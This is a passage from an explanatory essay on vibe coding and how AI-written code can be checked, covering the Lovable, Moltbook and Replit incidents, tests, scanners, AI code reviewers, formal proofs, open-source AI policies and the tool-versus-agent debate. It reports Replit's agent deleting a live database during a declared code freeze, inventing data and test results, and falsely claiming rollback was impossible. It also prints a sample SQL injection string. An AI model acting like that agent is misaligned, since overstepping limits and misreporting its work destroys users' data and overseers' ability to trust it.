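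On 20 March 2025, Palmer tried this on Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. He got the email addresses of about 500 users. When he pointed this out on X, Lovable denied there was a problem, then deleted its posts and took down the site, which later came back. Palmer and a colleague wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and tried the same method on each. It worked on 170, about 10%. The data they could reach included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, which are passwords that let a program use an outside service at the key owner's expense.

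The 10% could be too low for Lovable apps in general, because the script looked only at home pages and didn't log in. Palmer also doesn't say how many of the 303 weak points the script found exposed data that was meant to be private, and some may have been harmless.

Palmer reported the problem to Lovable on 21 March. On 24 April the company released a security scan, but it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule worked. A month later, Palmer tried Linkable again. Its database now seemed to have rules for logged-in users, but when he deleted the part of his request that identified him as a user, he could read the data again. He could also add a record that marked him as having paid.

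INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. That may be a fair reading of the contract, but Palmer suspected that many customers didn't fully understand these rules, and people can hardly take care of a setting they don't know exists.

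Reading the web page's code would probably not have caught the fault, because the page requested the right data. The fault was a rule missing from the database, like the hostname check missing in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment. A developer who knows Supabase could have looked for the rules first and found the gap without reading any of the page's code. Someone who didn't know about the rules could have asked an AI to explain every line of the page and found nothing wrong. Opening the app while logged out wouldn't have revealed the fault either, because the page showed each visitor only what it should.

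### Moltbook had the same gap ten months later

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, was briefly famous in early 2026. Its founder said on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. He said he had the overall design in mind and AI did the rest.

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed Moltbook as ordinary visitors on 31 January. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, within minutes they found a Supabase key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Supabase is designed for that key to be public and relies on row-level security rules to limit what people can do with it, but Moltbook didn't have those rules. The researchers could read 1.5 million access tokens, which work as passwords for the agents' accounts, along with about 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Some of those messages contained keys for OpenAI's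 services. Anyone who found the Supabase key could have taken over any account on the site.

The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent.

Fixing it took several attempts. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC. The first fix, at 23:29, protected some tables, and a second, at 00:13, protected others. The researchers then found they could still edit anyone's posts, which the founder's team blocked at 00:44. At 00:50 the researchers found more unprotected tables, including one with nearly 30,000 email addresses, and the team protected those by 01:00.

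Wiz traces the whole incident to a single configuration setting, but the problem was harder to catch than that suggests. The first fix blocked the original attack, and a founder checking alone might reasonably have stopped there. He needed someone to keep trying other ways in. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same exposure, so it was not especially well hidden.

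As with Lovable, the code might have looked fine to a careful reader, but someone who knew about the database's rules would have seen the problem after a short look at them. Palmer had published his findings eight months before Moltbook's exposure. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher, told Fortune (2026) that he had seen the same simple exposure in many other vibe-coded apps. Wiz, which sells security products and benefits from such stories, wants AI tools to switch on row-level security by default when they set up Supabase databases, so that an app's safety doesn't depend on its builder having heard of the feature. This seems sensible, and Palmer asked Lovable for much the same.

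### An agent that deleted a live database

Reading the code would not have prevented the best-known vibe coding accident, which had a different cause. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin spent about 100 hours building an app with Replit's coding agent and no developer. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, and his app held records on executives and companies.

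Before the deletion, on the eighth day, Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs by inventing data and reports, and that it had given a false account of a test result, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He then declared a code freeze, during which nothing should change. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

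When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. That was false too. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, and The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's public documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

SaaStr says the agent ignored the freeze, hid what it had done and gave false information. It attributes the deletion to "panic" after some database searches came back empty. That explanation probably comes from the agent's own messages, which had already proved unreliable, so the cause is less certain than the deletion itself.

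A freeze that exists only as a chat instruction doesn't stop an agent that has permission to delete data. SaaStr admits it never realised that the test and live versions of the app shared "the same single database", so every experiment ran on real records. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test and live databases automatically and to add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Replit's documentation now describes development and production databases that run on separate systems.

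Reviewing the app's code line by line would not have revealed the command that deleted the data, because the command was not part of the program. Someone who looked at the code or the data during the first week could still have noticed the invented entries, and a developer would probably have asked which database the test version used. Asking someone to approve the command might also have helped, though Anthropic's paid testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven.

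Lemkin could have made the two most useful checks without reading any code. Before loading real data, he could have asked where the test version kept its records and looked up in the documentation how to restore them. He later advised other vibe coders, "Accept your new role as QA engineer," meaning the person who tests software before release. That is reasonable advice, but he had been testing the app for days, and the agent had been inventing the test results it showed him.

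### Software for one person

These incidents don't show how often vibe coding ends badly. They became public because strangers' data was at risk or the victim had a large audience, and nobody writes security reports about small personal projects, such as a script that renames photos.

The strongest argument for vibe coding is that, for someone who can't program, the alternative to unread code is usually no program at all. In February 2025, Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist who isn't a programmer, built several small apps for himself and called them "software for one". The apps were limited and sometimes wrong, and in one case the AI invented customer reviews for a shopping site, but he was there to notice the errors. Some of Fawzy and colleagues' sources describe office workers building small automations that their IT departments would otherwise have had to make. Willison argues that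 nobody should need a computer science degree to get a computer to do a tedious job. He expects some vibe coders to become proficient programmers, because the practice removes most of the initial difficulty of learning to program.

Experienced developers also benefit from vibe coding when they build prototypes. A prototype tests whether an idea is worth pursuing, and if it isn't, any time spent reading the code was wasted. Among the sources that Siddeeq and colleagues considered strong enough to compare, 34 of 55 reported a short-term gain in productivity and three reported a loss, while 15 of 19 reported that the code became harder to maintain over time. Harder maintenance doesn't matter if the prototype is soon thrown away. However, most of the sources specifically about vibe coding did not measure productivity and relied on people's impressions or unsupported claims.

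Some people who can vibe code won't want to. The commentator Matthew Yglesias wrote after five months that he would rather buy software from professional companies that use AI well. Willison agreed, saying he could probably learn to fix his own plumbing from videos but would rather hire a plumber.

Willison sees no problem with vibe coding a personal tool whose bugs can harm only its owner, but he calls vibe coding software for other people "grossly irresponsible". By that standard, Moltbook's founder went wrong by inviting 17,000 people to rely on code that nobody had checked, not by building it without reading the code. A sandbox can help keep a project from harming others. Willison's example is Claude Artifacts, Anthropic's tool for making small apps inside a chat, which at the time prevented those apps from contacting other websites. The same restriction rules out much of what people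 want to build, including anything that shares data between users.

Small projects also tend to grow. Someone may show a working prototype to friends and soon be storing their email addresses in it, without anyone having decided that it should now meet a higher standard. Siddeeq and colleagues found 56 sources that discussed vibe coding for prototypes and 43 that discussed it for software in real use, but none that evaluated the move from prototype to real use or tested a rule for deciding when a prototype is ready.

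## What can stand in for reading every line?

Developers with more code than they can read can check it by running tests, using a scanner, asking a second AI for a review, or having an AI prove that the code has a particular property. Some open-source projects instead make whoever submits AI-written code responsible for it, so that reviewers have less to work out themselves.

Reading every line is an imperfect standard for judging these substitutes. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 people reviewed code that failed to check what users typed, a mistake similar to the one in the flawed login. Most had at least three years of professional experience. Some who missed the flaw found it once the researchers warned them that there was one, but 60 people still couldn't find it.

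### Tests

A test shows how code behaves on one input, and the flawed login gives the right answer for almost any ordinary name. A tester might happen to try O'Brien and find the flaw, because the apostrophe ends the name early and the database reports an error. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, doesn't reveal the flaw, because a single test with Maria's correct password is enough to mark the faulty line as covered.

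An AI can write the tests too. If the same model writes the code and the tests, it may well leave the same case out of both. The tests can also look more thorough than they are. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people who review code, and one complained that AI "frequently hallucinates mock data, tests tautologies, or misses critical edge cases". Here is a simplified example of a test that proves nothing:

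```
fake_database = always_answer("no such user")
result = login("maria' OR '1'='1", "anything", fake_database)
check(result == "refused")
```

Developers often replace a real database with a fake one so that their tests run quickly. This test uses a fake database, which returns a fixed answer without interpreting the command, so the flawed login passes even when the test tries the attack from the first section. Anyone skimming the test list will see a green tick next to "rejects SQL injection" and be reassured. To catch the flaw, the test needs a real database that includes Maria's record.

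A developer can instead choose test inputs and expected results before asking for any code. Twenty such cases are much quicker to read than a 300-line change, and the AI's assumptions can't influence them, though the developer's own blind spots still can. Passing tests also doesn't guarantee that code is acceptable. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

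### Scanners

A scanner searches code for patterns that its makers know to be dangerous. To look for SQL injection, it traces data from the places where outside input enters the program, such as the name box on the login page, to the places where the program sends commands to a database. It raises a warning if the input arrives without passing through a known defence. It should flag the flawed login almost at once. A scanner also works as well on the 24th change of the day as on the first, which most reviewers can't do.

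Scanners are weaker at detecting missing code, such as the hostname check in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, and they don't help with faults outside the code, such as Moltbook's missing database rules. False warnings are also a problem, because a developer who has dismissed twenty of them may dismiss the next warning without reading it.

### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer can read the change, search the rest of the project and comment on anything that looks wrong, without needing a list of known patterns. Some developers already do part of this by asking the assistant for a security check, as in Mousavi and colleagues' follow-up prompts. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI reviewers are good enough for a "lights-off" factory, where AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

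CRBugBench is a benchmark built from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Half of its 1,000 public tasks use bugs that a human reviewer caught before the change was merged, and half use bugs reported afterwards. To trace the source of a bug reported later, the researchers looked up which pull request had last touched the lines that the fix changed. This method can wrongly pick out a harmless change, such as a tidy-up, so they used an AI model to filter out bad matches. They then checked 40 bugs themselves and judged 37 valid. The public tasks come from 98 GitHub projects, and another 800 tasks come from two very large private codebases at one company.

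Each AI reviewer received a copy of the project, the proposed change and its description. The researchers didn't mention that there was a bug, and they restricted internet access. The reviewer wrote a list of findings in order of severity, and three AI models voted on whether any of them matched the known bug. On a sample of 40 reviews, their verdicts agreed closely with the researchers' own. These are some of the detection rates for the top five findings on the public tasks:

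| Model | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found only after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

The second column is more impressive because these bugs had got past whatever human review the projects did. Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of them. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. Across all the tasks, an Opus 5 review averaged about $3 and ten minutes. Newer models have come out since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

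These percentages are shares of only the bugs that somebody eventually found. The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms. Opus 5 produced about six findings per review, and the study doesn't show how many of those that didn't match a known bug were worth reading. In the earlier algebra, the benchmark estimates d, the chance of catching a flawed change, but not f, the chance of objecting to a sound one.

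The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of files. They also did worse on bug fixes, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked and missed what else it broke. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the diff as when finding it required knowledge of the rest of the project. On the company's private code, detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, but this difference explains only a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may have occurred because the models had seen the public projects in training.

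The reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They ran code in about 8% of their steps and spent most of the others reading and searching. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what it was supposed to do. In another task, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

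The Selenium mistake is worrying for AI-written code, which often comes with a fluent description and many comments. If the agent has misunderstood its own code, the misunderstanding will appear in both, and the AI reviewer may treat them as confirmation. Using several models doesn't seem to solve this. When Yang and colleagues pooled three reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol, detection rose by 2.4 points for bugs caught before merging and 4.6 points for bugs found later. Pooling reviews from three different models helped slightly less.

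Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best AI reviewer, Opus 5, would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. By the benchmark's design, people caught half of the bugs, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 points. The estimate assumes that human reviewers would find the same bugs with an AI's list in front of them as they found without one.

### What reviewers do with an AI's review

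An earlier experiment that Yang and colleagues cite gives reason to doubt that assumption. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted problems in the programs, from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and others from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as the work of an AI.

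Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points in their final reviews. Those who started from GPT-4's list or the complete one mostly commented on the places it mentioned, while those who started without a list commented on a much wider range. GPT-4's help increased the number of minor problems they reported, but not the number of serious ones. Neither list saved time, because developers had to understand each point and check it against the code. The lists didn't make developers more confident in their reviews either.

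GPT-4 is now old, and a better model would list more of the serious faults. But the complete list also narrowed developers' attention, so a better model wouldn't necessarily remove that problem. If reviewers checked only the places Opus 5 flagged and accepted all its correct findings, they would catch 71.9% of the benchmark's bugs instead of 82.1%. Missing bugs because the model didn't flag them is the error of omission that Parasuraman and Manzey described in older kinds of automation.

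Developers don't accept every comment an AI reviewer makes. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,791 comments by AI reviewers on 342 Python projects on GitHub. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Copilot's higher rate doesn't necessarily make it the better reviewer, because many of its resolved comments were about documentation or alternative approaches, whereas 88% of those from Cursor and Codex were about code that didn't work properly. A comment also counts as resolved whenever someone closes the discussion, even if they changed nothing.

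The best predictor of a resolved comment was whether it included replacement code that the developer could apply directly. This is convenient, but the developer is again accepting a suggestion, this time from a second AI.

Developers left 15,652 AI review comments unresolved and replied to 1,056 of them. Cynthia and colleagues sorted 470 of these discussions by hand. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 the AI was wrong. In another 114, the developer had accepted the point but not closed the discussion. Rejecting a bad comment takes knowledge of the project, so a vibe coder, who doesn't know which parts of the code are intentional, might accept a "correction" that breaks something.

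An industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, which Yang and colleagues cite, had similarly mixed results. Developers acted on many of the AI's comments but complained of faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average. Yang and colleagues recommend letting AI review alone only when a change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm. For anything more important, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. Their results support keeping a person involved, but their study didn't test how well that person would decide.

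### Proofs that a machine can check

Even 20 characters of typed input allow about 10^48 combinations, which is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. Formal verification means stating a property of a program mathematically and proving that the program always has it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows from the ones before.

Formal verification used to take far too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on many generated inputs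 and watching for crashes. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases had to fix them before it could complete a proof.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Nobody has to read them, because the proof checker verifies them. This is why the computer scientist Kleppmann, in *Prediction* (2025), would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have a human review it. If a model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

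A proof establishes only the property that was stated. For these libraries, the property is roughly that the program finishes normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the result is much stronger than any amount of testing. But a library that always sorted names in the wrong order without crashing would still satisfy the property.

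So would a version of the flawed login that handled database errors gracefully. It doesn't crash when the stranger gets in as Maria. To rule out the attack, somebody has to state a property about who gets in:

```
For every possible name and password:
    if login(name, password) lets the visitor in as user U, then
        U is in the database, and
        U's name is exactly the name typed, and
        U's stored password = scramble(password typed)
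```

Nobody could prove this for the flawed login. When the stranger types `maria' OR '1'='1`, the site logs them in as maria, which isn't the name they typed, so the condition on U's name is false. The stored password doesn't match either. A proof should be possible for the correct version with question marks, but it would have to include the assumption that the database treats the supplied values only as values.

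The property takes a minute to read, however long the code is, and still applies if an agent rewrites the whole program. But a login that refuses everybody also satisfies it, so the developer needs a second property stating that a user with the right name and password does get in. Neither property limits how many passwords a stranger may try, ensures that `scramble` is hard to reverse, or ensures that the visitor's password travels over an encrypted connection. A developer who has never heard of password guessing won't notice that the missing limit on attempts matters.

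Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift from proving a property to knowing whether it is the one you wanted. The OSS-Fuzz libraries avoided this problem because almost everyone wants a program not to crash, so nobody had to decide what each library was for. Developers would have to decide what a login should do, or a payment system with its own refund rules. An AI can draft the properties too, but it may leave out the same case it left out of the code. Researchers could measure how much this matters by showing developers a proved property and asking what it doesn't cover.

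### Rules that make the submitter answer for the code

Open-source projects have a further problem, because reviewers often do not know the person who prompted the AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by Hora and Robbes, who found AI-related policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

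LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers (the programs that turn source code into instructions for a computer), lets contributors use any tool they like, but they "must read and review all LLM-generated code or text" before asking anyone else to. They should also be able to answer questions about what they submit, and they are "fully accountable" for it. LLVM bans agents that act on its sites without human approval, and review tools that post comments no human has checked. No one may use AI on the easy tasks that the project sets aside for beginners to learn from.

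Under LLVM's "golden rule", the project should gain more from a contribution than it costs its reviewers in time. LLVM calls contributions that break this rule "extractive". One of its examples of a good AI-assisted contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a change to a program preserves its meaning. With the proof, the reviewer doesn't have to take the contributor's word that the meaning is preserved.

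*Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* sets a stricter standard for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it, and maintainers may reject the work of those who can't without detailed review. The project also asks contributors to disclose their tools, and to include the prompts if a few short ones produced most of the code. Another kernel document, *AI Coding Assistants*, bars an AI from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies their right to submit the code. The human who adds it takes full responsibility. An AI that finds a bug must also try to produce a way to demonstrate it, because maintainers have been wasting time on reports that nobody verified.

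The Zig programming language's *Code of Conduct* bans "LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose", along with AI translation, spell-checking and bug-finding. According to Willison (2026), Zig's Loris Cro defends the ban by arguing that maintainers review newcomers' work to help some of them become trusted contributors. Even a perfect AI-written change wouldn't serve that purpose. LLVM's maintainers share this concern and object when newcomers pass their feedback straight to a model, but LLVM bans AI only from beginners' tasks.

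Zig's rule against AI-written code can keep out useful improvements. Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic owns and develops with heavy AI assistance, keeps its own copy of Zig and recently made it compile Bun four times faster. Zig wouldn't accept that improvement if AI wrote any of it.

A rule that requires understanding is also hard to enforce, since maintainers, like researchers, can't observe understanding. Linux kernel maintainers may keep asking for a fuller explanation until they are satisfied that the contributor knows how the code works. That will expose some people who don't, but others will send back a good answer written by a chatbot. LLVM recommends that contributors write the description of a change themselves, which would at least make them try to explain it.

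### Who bears the cost of review?

Rahman and colleagues' survey helps explain why projects want such rules. Of their 239 respondents, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 61% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem. One respondent called the exchange unsustainable if it "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman and colleagues use the term reviewability debt for the work that falls on reviewers when a change looks finished but nobody has explained it, checked it properly or agreed to maintain it.

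They also asked how willing reviewers would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated checks. This table gives the share who said they were likely or very likely to do so:

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Making the program faster | 23.0% | 12.1% |
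| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is widest for reorganised code, which is supposed to behave as it did before, though tests may miss a change. It is small for security-sensitive code, because hardly anyone would accept that unexplained from a person either. The measured gaps are probably larger than the real ones, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. The question about AI always came second, so respondents could see the comparison, and it asked specifically about extra explanation from a human.

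Most respondents said they set conditions before reviewing AI-written work. Two-thirds wanted the automated checks to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Nearly half of LeadDev's respondents held the person who requested a change accountable for it. The most popular response to suspected low-effort work from newcomers was to ask them to show they understood it (56%). Only 13% would simply close a request that appeared to be unmodified AI output.

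These standards are self-reported, and people who answer a survey about AI pull requests probably care more about the subject than most. Review practice looks much less strict in the GitHub records from mid-2025, when more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. Habits may have changed since, or the strict reviewers may work on different projects.

### Do the rules catch more flaws?

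There is less evidence for the rules than for the tools. Researchers have tried tests, scanners and AI reviewers on code with known faults, so they know roughly what each one misses. The policies of LLVM, the kernel and Zig rest mainly on their maintainers' experience. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues that found more disclosure, richer discussion and differences in code quality in projects with explicit AI policies. But projects that write a policy may well have reviewed more carefully already.

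Disclosure is one of the few common rules that researchers have tested on reviewers. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eye movements over code with and without a label saying that an LLM had generated it. Reviewers spent longer on labelled code but didn't examine it differently. The researchers had planted faults in the code but deliberately didn't measure whether reviewers found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

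Telling reviewers to focus on security is a much simpler measure with better support. In the online experiment for *Less is More* (2022), reviewers given this instruction were far more likely to find the vulnerability than those free to review as usual. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the change, made no significant further difference. The experiment used human reviewers and predates coding agents, but the same instruction is easy to try on an AI-written login.

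Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents wanted to send risky AI-written changes to a particular person. Of 171 proposals for team rules, 26 would do this, for example by requiring whoever is responsible for the login system to approve any change to it. The survey didn't test whether this catches more flaws. It probably would, since Bacchelli and Bird's programmers thought reviewers who knew the files gave deeper feedback. But it also gives more code to the people with the least time to read it, and a senior engineer can approve code they don't understand as easily as anyone else can.

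## Is the person who runs the code still exercising judgment?

Rules that make contributors answer for their code assume that a person has really decided to accept it. A similar assumption underlies an old argument in AI safety that an AI which only gives answers is safer than one that acts, because a person decides what to do with each answer and can reject a harmful one. That protects people only if the decision depends on whether the answer is harmful. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study were free to reject the poisoned assistant's suggestions but still accepted some insecure ones.

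### The case for AI that only advises

Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), made this argument while explaining why the charity evaluator GiveWell, which he then co-directed, wouldn't recommend a group that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. His example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by things like distance and traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who doesn't like it can ask for another or ignore it. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool and contrasted it with an agent:

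```
tool:   (1) work out which action scores best
        (2) show a person that action, its likely effects
            and the alternatives
agent:  (1) work out which action scores best
        (2) carry it out
```

He thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all software, so they could build even a very powerful AI as a tool. He also expected people to drop some of their checks over time, once it was clear that the steps they were checking worked as intended.

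In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the group Karnofsky was criticising, argued that showing a person the best action is much harder than it sounds. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody may be able to confirm that the protein folds as the AI predicts. The person can refuse the answer but has no grounds for doing so. Telling the AI to make its plans understandable creates another problem, because a system that picks explanations by their effect on people may pick one that persuades them of something false.

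Yudkowsky also pointed out that plenty of software acts without human approval. Computers rearrange their memory and cars adjust their fuel mix on their own, because human advice would take too much effort to get or add too little. But he admitted that he hadn't got far in saying precisely what people gain when a human "approves a suggestion" made by an AI.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AI tools won't stay tools for long, for two reasons. The first is that a system able to act can learn more, by running experiments and choosing which data to look at. A coding agent that runs its own program and reads the error has this advantage over an assistant that can only guess whether its code works. The second is economic, since if a person accounts for half the time a process takes, the process can never run more than twice as fast, however fast the machine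 becomes.

The same calculation applies to code. If an agent takes an hour to write a 300-line change and a person takes 45 minutes to read it, the work takes 105 minutes. Even if the agent finished instantly, the reading would still take 45 minutes, so the work could be at most 2.3 times faster. Cutting the reading to 11 minutes would raise that limit to about 9.5 times. A team therefore gains more from checking less as the agent gets better.

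Branwen expects people to check less anyway as their trust grows, and gives the example of chess played by humans and programs together. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested, and from around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Branwen accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

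Karnofsky later lost some of his confidence in tools. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he says he no longer thought the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few AI experts were worried. In the longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he adds that advances in machine learning had made agents look easier to build than tools, and had made it harder to see how a system reaches its answers. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

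### Why code is a hard case

A driver who follows a bad route from Google Maps carries it out one turn at a time. If it leads to a closed bridge, the driver sees the barrier and stops, without needing to know how the software chose the route. When a developer runs code, the computer carries out every step with whatever access the developer has given it, usually too fast for anyone to notice a bad step and stop it.

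A code suggestion also gives the person less information than Karnofsky's tool would. His tool would show an action with its likely effects and the alternatives, while a code suggestion shows only the action. The flawed login code includes its database command but doesn't show what a stranger could do with it, and a model that missed the flaw will probably not mention it in any explanation.

A single decision to accept code also covers many later actions. Once a login page is live, its code runs whenever someone tries to log in, on usernames that nobody had typed when the developer accepted it.

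In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in factories and cockpits. She wrote that it makes no sense for a computer to give an operator instructions if the operator is only a "transducer", a part that turns a signal into a movement, since the computer could switch on a more reliable one. A person who copies code from a chat window and runs it unread is likewise only passing on the computer's instructions. The AI is then a tool in name only, and letting an agent run the command itself changes very little.

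### What would make it a real decision?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person who supervises an AI system reduces the risk only if they can change what happens, know enough about the situation, are in control of their own actions, and want to prevent the harm. The ability to change things has to be real, unlike a broken stop button, which they call a "pseudo-option". The person's knowledge only has to be good enough for the purpose, not perfect.

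*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that an intervention can be possible in principle and still take too much effort, time or money in practice. Applied to somebody accepting code, these conditions suggest four questions:

- Could they tell a bad result from a good one?
- Could they refuse it at a cost they can bear?
- Do they have any evidence that doesn't come from the AI?
- Would they have decided differently if the code had been worse?

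The question about worse code matters most, because its answer shows whether the decision made any difference. In the earlier algebra for acceptance rates, the decision makes a difference if the person rejects flawed code more often than sound code. The other three questions help explain the answer but don't guarantee it. Most of Anthropic's paid testers could presumably have recognised the dangerous command, and refusing it took one click, but few refused it.

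Someone who runs the program and looks at the result has independent evidence, unlike someone who only reads the agent's report of a successful test. Jason Lemkin's agent, for example, invented some of its results. A review by another AI is only partly independent, since different models often miss the same bugs.

Whether a developer is exercising judgment also depends on the kind of flaw. The same developer may reliably reject code that crashes but never reject code that lacks a hostname check.

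These questions are demanding, and plenty of reviews before AI would have done badly on them, probably including many that Bacchelli and Bird studied at Microsoft. It is also hard to find out what a reviewer would have done with worse code without planting some. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make a system fail on purpose to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it, but a little less trust might help people who review AI-written code.

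### A familiar line, a large change and an unread program

Accepting a suggestion can be a real decision even if it takes a second. For example, a developer types half of a command to close a file and the assistant completes it. The developer already knew what the line should be, without any help from the AI, so they can tell at once whether the suggestion is right. They would have stopped if the line had been different, and rejecting it would have taken only a keystroke and a few seconds of typing.

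A developer can exercise judgment and still be wrong, as when they accept the flawed login line that they would have written themselves.

Approving a large change made by an agent is harder to classify, because developers can do very different work before they approve it. A developer who planned the change, asked for it in small steps, and knows the project will probably notice if the agent has solved the wrong problem. METR's study of maintainers suggests that people with enough knowledge and time do reject code that looks finished.

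Suppose a developer is reviewing a dozen unfamiliar files at the end of the day. To refuse the change, they would have to send the work back or spend two hours writing it by hand, and half of Wu and colleagues' respondents admitted to sometimes avoiding that kind of effort. If the agent also wrote the tests, passing them is weak evidence that the code is correct. This developer would still refuse a change that broke the program but would probably accept one with a missing security check, so their approval is close to a formality for that kind of flaw.

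A vibe coder with no programming knowledge might build a booking page for a tennis club. By using the page, they can see for themselves whether it shows the right courts and whether a booking goes through. They can easily ask for another version or give up on the idea. They may therefore judge everything visible as well as a programmer would, and perhaps better if they know the club. But they couldn't tell whether a stranger could download the members' phone numbers, so they would have accepted the page either way.

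But they also have to decide whether to let the club use it. Even without reading code, they can know that they can't judge whether the page is safe, and they can keep it to themselves or ask somebody to check it. Publishing it anyway is a decision they can fairly be held responsible for.

### Does judgment move to a higher level?

Viktor Farcic, a software engineer and author, doesn't think developers need to read every line. In DevOps Paradox's *AI Writes the Code. Who Understands It?* (2026), an episode of the podcast he co-hosts, he says he spends most of his review time on interfaces, where a program meets its users or other programs. He argues that a well-built interface shows that its author understood the problem. He thinks people used to read every line simply because they could. He runs 25 agents in five teams, and he believes he understands more code than ever but a smaller share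 of each system.

The obvious comparison is with compilers, which turn source code into computer instructions that hardly any developer reads. Developers also build on libraries whose code they have never opened. People still credit them with judgment about what the program should do. On this view, choosing goals, interfaces and limits for an agent is the same kind of judgment at a higher level of abstraction.

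The trouble with the comparison is that a request to an AI leaves far more undecided than source code does. Source code determines what happens to any name a visitor types, and the compiler only works out how the machine will do it. If a developer compiles the flawed login, the flaw was already in the source, where the developer could find it. But both the flawed version and the correct one satisfy a request for "a login page", so the AI fills in the rest, and not always in the same way. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the code already in the project strongly affected how often the same request produced safe code.

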